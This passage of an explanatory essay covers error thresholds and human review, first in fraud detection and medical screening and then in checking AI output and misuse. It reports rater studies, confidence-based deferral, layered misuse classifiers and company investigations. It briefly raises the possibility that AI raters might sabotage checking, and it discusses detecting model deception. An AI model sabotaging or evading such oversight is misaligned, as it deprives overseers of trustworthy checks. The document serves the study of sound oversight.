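| Cost of a false alarm | A refused or delayed customer | Anxiety, more tests, sometimes a biopsy | An intrusive investigation of a family |

Breast cancer is so rare that most recalls are false alarms, even in the best Swedish results. Screening can tolerate this because a recall leads to a more accurate test, whereas a bank that blocks a payment may never learn whether it was right. In child protection, many calls concern troubled families, so a list of rare suspicious cases would be of little use to call screeners. The hard part of their job is telling serious cases from less serious ones.

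Slow feedback is less of a problem in medical screening than in fraud detection because tumours do not adapt to evade the software. The Swedish radiologists could work with one version of Transpara for 20 months, while a fraud model can miss much of a new attack within weeks. A new scanner can still make a threshold unsuitable, however. In child protection, parents are not adversaries as fraudsters are, but they might stop asking for help if they learn that using public services can raise their score, which would harm the families and make the data less reliable.

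In fraud detection, a company can assign values to *C* and *L* and calculate a threshold. Health services rarely state these values, and their practice varies. With AI, radiologists in MASAI recalled 2.3 healthy women for each cancer they found, and those in PRAIM recalled 4.6. Allegheny County faced a harder version of this choice when it set the cut-off for its label at 18 out of 20. It had to accept some number of needless investigations for each child it protected, and parents, children and officials would probably not agree on what that number should be.

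## Checking the output and use of AI systems

AI companies face much the same problems as banks and screening programmes. Their models produce far more text than people can read, serious failures are rare, and checkers often can't be sure whether an answer is wrong or a user means harm. The companies rely on people for two kinds of checking. Raters judge samples of a model's answers to help train the model or measure its quality. Investigators look into accounts that may be using a released model for crime, propaganda or spying.

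### Why raters need help

Companies commonly train chatbots by having human raters compare answers, then making the model more likely to produce the kind the raters prefer. If raters miss the mistakes in fluent answers, they teach the model to make more of them. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from advanced AI, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) warn that raters may also favour answers that agree with their own opinions or, especially when tired, long answers.

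Rating a model's output gets harder as models improve. Few people could tell whether a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, was brilliant or a blunder. Shah and colleagues propose amplified oversight, which uses AI to help people judge AI. The aim is feedback as good as a person could give if they understood all of the model's reasons and had unlimited time to reflect.

One example is a model that writes legal contracts of several thousand pages. A lawyer would need a very long time to check one. If a second model flags a possible flaw in a few lines, the lawyer can quickly judge those lines. The alerts in the German breast screening study worked in a similar way.

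Shah and colleagues expect people and AI to work best together when their strengths differ. A company can give raters an AI assistant or divide the cases between human and AI raters. Shah and colleagues warn that automation bias could cancel the benefit of involving people.

### Dividing the work by confidence

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested both approaches at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). Raters judged whether each of 1,918 sentences was accurate, such as a claim that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilisers for algae. The sentences came from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini had given in late 2023 and early 2024. Three specially trained fact-checkers had already judged every sentence, and the researchers treated their majority verdict as the truth.

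The AI rater was a version of Gemini trained on human demonstrations. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained whether they supported each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted results and took the most common verdict. The AI's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that produced this verdict. If 33 runs remained and 20 produced the verdict "accurate", the confidence was 0.61.

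The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. The 475 people recruited online who checked them without AI were right 75.1% of the time. Taking the majority verdict of the five or six people who rated each sentence raised accuracy to 80.6%, or 84.7% according to an appendix. Both figures are below the AI's.

The researchers then used confidence-based deferral, in which people decided every sentence where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower. On these 280 sentences, about 15% of the total, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%, a difference of about 30 sentences. Overall accuracy rose to 89.3%, higher than either people or the AI achieved alone.

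Jain and colleagues chose the threshold using the same sentences they tested the method on, so the gain may be slightly exaggerated. But the method also beat the AI at a range of thresholds below 0.74. The method worked because the AI's confidence was a fairly good guide to its accuracy, and because people's accuracy fell less than the AI's on the difficult sentences.

### What to show the rater

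Next, Jain and colleagues tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences it was unsure about. They divided raters into ten groups of about 72. One group worked without help, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output. The table shows how often individual raters were right on the 280 sentences. The 45% figure is an estimate based on the other results in its row.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI verdict right | AI verdict wrong |
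|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Two AI cases for opposite verdicts | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

Seeing the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped raters greatly when the AI was right and hurt them about as much when it was wrong. The overall gain of 2.5 percentage points could easily be due to chance. Raters who saw only the search results and quotations the AI had collected, without its conclusions, improved by eight points when the AI was right and did no worse when it was wrong.

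The opposing cases were a simple form of AI debate, in which two copies of a model argue before a human judge. Shah and colleagues plan to pursue debate more than any other method. Here it neither misled raters nor helped them. These raters had twice as much to read as any other group, and the model had not been trained to argue both sides.

The quotations' success should be interpreted with some caution. Jain and colleagues compared nine kinds of help with no help, and the *p*-value for the quotations was 0.023. If none of the nine had any effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one *p*-value this low would still occur almost a fifth of the time.

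The study's best result came from a follow-up in which 264 people saw the quotations. Their majority verdict was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised overall accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%. However, many of them may have taken part before, and no comparison group worked without help at the same time. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement may therefore have come from practice.

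### When practice made the help harmful

A third round tested raters from the same pool, who now had more experience of checking facts, with and without AI help. Without it, they were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. On the 280 difficult sentences, their accuracy rose from 67.3% in the second round to 74.1%.

The quotations no longer made a clear difference. Seeing the AI's full output, including its confidence, reduced accuracy on the difficult sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%, a drop unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.004).

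The AI was still right on only 60.5% of these sentences, so better raters could lose more accuracy by following it. In the second round, raters who saw everything except the confidence score had been right 69.8% of the time. The AI's verdicts may therefore have moved raters' accuracy towards about 70% in both rounds, slightly raising it for beginners and lowering it for people who could do better alone.

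Dividing the sentences by confidence still worked. With practised raters, overall accuracy was 90.3% without AI help, 90.5% with the quotations and 88.9% with the full output. So most of the lasting benefit came from sending people the right cases and letting them gain experience. A company that tests an assistant on new staff should test it again a year later, with some staff working unaided for comparison.

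In a separate test, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. Overall accuracy did not clearly improve, and raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still followed its mistakes.

### From a flag to an investigation

AI companies have to find misuse among ordinary conversations. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a page about its investigation team, describes how the company does this. Leads come from detection tools, enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources. Investigators work out what the user was doing and, if the evidence allows, who the user is. The company then bans the accounts involved and uses the findings to improve its classifiers.

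Those classifiers are themselves language models. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes versions of Claude that each look for a particular type of violation during a conversation. Shah and colleagues recommend layered monitoring, in which a system that costs little to run checks everything and passes suspicious or unclear cases to a more capable and expensive one.

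Suppose a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, of which 1,000 involve serious misuse. A classifier that uses little compute catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others.

| After this stage | Real cases | False alarms | Precision | Staff needed at ten minutes per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap classifier | 900 | 100,000 | 0.9% | About 2,100 |
| More capable model | 810 | 1,000 | 45% | About 38 |

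The second row is based on the more capable model keeping 90% of the real cases and only 1% of the false alarms. The 1% is optimistic if both models wrongly flag the same innocent requests. Investigators would also never see 190 of the 1,000 real cases.

An investigator can add evidence from outside the company. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts probably run from China. One produced posts blaming data centres for higher electricity prices, and the other criticised American tariffs and technology policy.

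OpenAI's investigators traced text from the second group to accounts on the social network X. Other X accounts, falsely claiming that ChatGPT users' data had been stolen, repeatedly shared or replied to these accounts' posts. None of the accounts spreading the false claim appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models. Accounts from both sets also quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours of each other. All the accounts quoting it were new and had few or no followers, and the investigators concluded that they probably belonged to one network. This is link analysis again, and a classifier given only ChatGPT conversations could not have made the connection.

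The investigators also recorded that they could not identify the organisation behind the second group, and that they thought a shared set of images was too little evidence to tie the group to an earlier campaign. A single risk score could not have shown these specific gaps in the evidence. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) explains that such activity seldom stays on one platform and sometimes involves several companies' models, so each company may hold only part of the evidence.

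### What the companies do not disclose

These investigations cover a tiny part of enforcement. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day. No team could investigate each ban as OpenAI investigated its two groups. An Anthropic analysis of cyber misuse covered only 832 accounts banned over a year, which the company had found through automated safeguards and human investigation.

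Published cases provide little evidence of how well detection works overall. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and presents them as the most notable cases, not typical ones. They show that investigators can uncover elaborate schemes, but published cases necessarily exclude those a company missed. OpenAI's June report does not state how many accounts the company banned, how it first noticed them, or a false-positive rate. Some secrecy is reasonable because details of detection could help future offenders.

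Anthropic's figures on appeals give a rough idea of how many bans are mistaken. In the first half of 2026, users filed 398,000 appeals and the company overturned 42,000 bans. If every wrongly banned user appealed and won, 0.4% of bans were mistaken. If the users who appealed were typical of everyone banned, about 11% were mistaken, or 1.2 million accounts. The true rate could fall outside this range, since Anthropic may have rejected valid appeals.

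These figures also don't measure errors in detecting dangerous misuse, because Anthropic bans accounts for other reasons too, such as use from unsupported countries. Anthropic had reported 1.45 million bans for the previous six months. Without a breakdown by cause, outsiders can't tell whether the nearly eightfold rise reflects more abuse, more users or stricter detection.

A company could measure wrongful bans without revealing its methods by having a second team review a random sample of 1,000 banned accounts. If the team found 20 mistakes, the estimated share of wrongful bans would be 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.2% to 3.1%. Missed misuse is much harder to measure. In the invented example, one conversation in 100,000 involved serious misuse, so a random sample of 10,000 conversations would probably contain none. Planted test cases would provide some evidence, with the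 same limits as planted frauds in a bank's review queue.

### Will people know when they are right?

These checks assume that people can still recognise a bad answer or a dangerous request. The main reason to expect people to remain useful is that they make different mistakes from models. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* measured this on 3,957 questions, such as whether a model was lying or an AI agent's plan was unsafe. The majority answer of three online raters was right on 62.5% of the questions, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3%. On 12.7% of the questions, the raters' majority answer was right and Sonnet was wrong.

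A second model would have helped less than people would. On a scale where 0 means two parties' errors are unrelated and 1 means they are identical, people and models scored 0.41, while Sonnet and Gemini scored 0.60. Always choosing the correct answer when either party gave it would have produced about 78% to 79% accuracy for people and one of the models, against 75% for the two models. However, the researchers picked tasks on which a model scored below 70%, so there is probably less for people to correct in everyday use.

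Jain and colleagues also argue for keeping people involved because AI raters might one day sabotage the checking, and society has far more experience guarding against untrustworthy people than against untrustworthy AI. They add that people are right by definition about what people want. That is a good reason to consult people about a model's goals and rules, but it doesn't require a person to check each answer.

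The opposing argument is that people will stop recognising the cases where they are right, and there are already signs of this when they work with AI. In the same set of safety questions, people without help were right on 36.7% of those that Sonnet got wrong, while people shown three possible answers from Sonnet were right on 20.6%. Overall accuracy was nearly the same (62.5% without help and 61.7% with it) because people with help did better where Sonnet was right. A company that tracked only the average would not notice that its raters had stopped correcting many of the model's errors. The researchers did not assign raters to the conditions at random, so other differences may have contributed.

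Software was no better at choosing which cases to give to people. Across 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and sources of human answers, even the best rule for each combination scored on average 0.3 percentage points below the people or the model alone, whichever did better. Confidence was also a poor guide in the study by Xu and colleagues, and on tests of deception it was no better than chance. In fact-checking, people and the model could usefully divide the work because confidence was informative.

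The two arguments are compatible. Suppose a model is right on 99% of yes-or-no questions, a person is right on 80%, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 questions, they will disagree 206 times, and the person will be right in eight of those disagreements. A sensible person who knew these numbers would defer to the model every time, so those eight model errors would go uncorrected.

Better evidence could help raters find those eight cases. A model that points to a few lines of a contract gives a lawyer something to check, even if the lawyer could not have written the contract. According to Shah and colleagues' summary, debate has helped in some experiments where the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, but has brought little benefit where the judge had the same information as the debaters. Debate also depends on whether an honest debater can expose a bad argument efficiently,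 which researchers have not yet established for the hardest questions.

A company could also treat each disagreement as an alert instead of asking the rater to settle it. In this example, the alerts would have a precision of about 4%, so investigators would examine 26 disagreements for each error they found. That would be a waste of time for most chatbot answers, but it could be worthwhile for a model that controls payments or writes security software.
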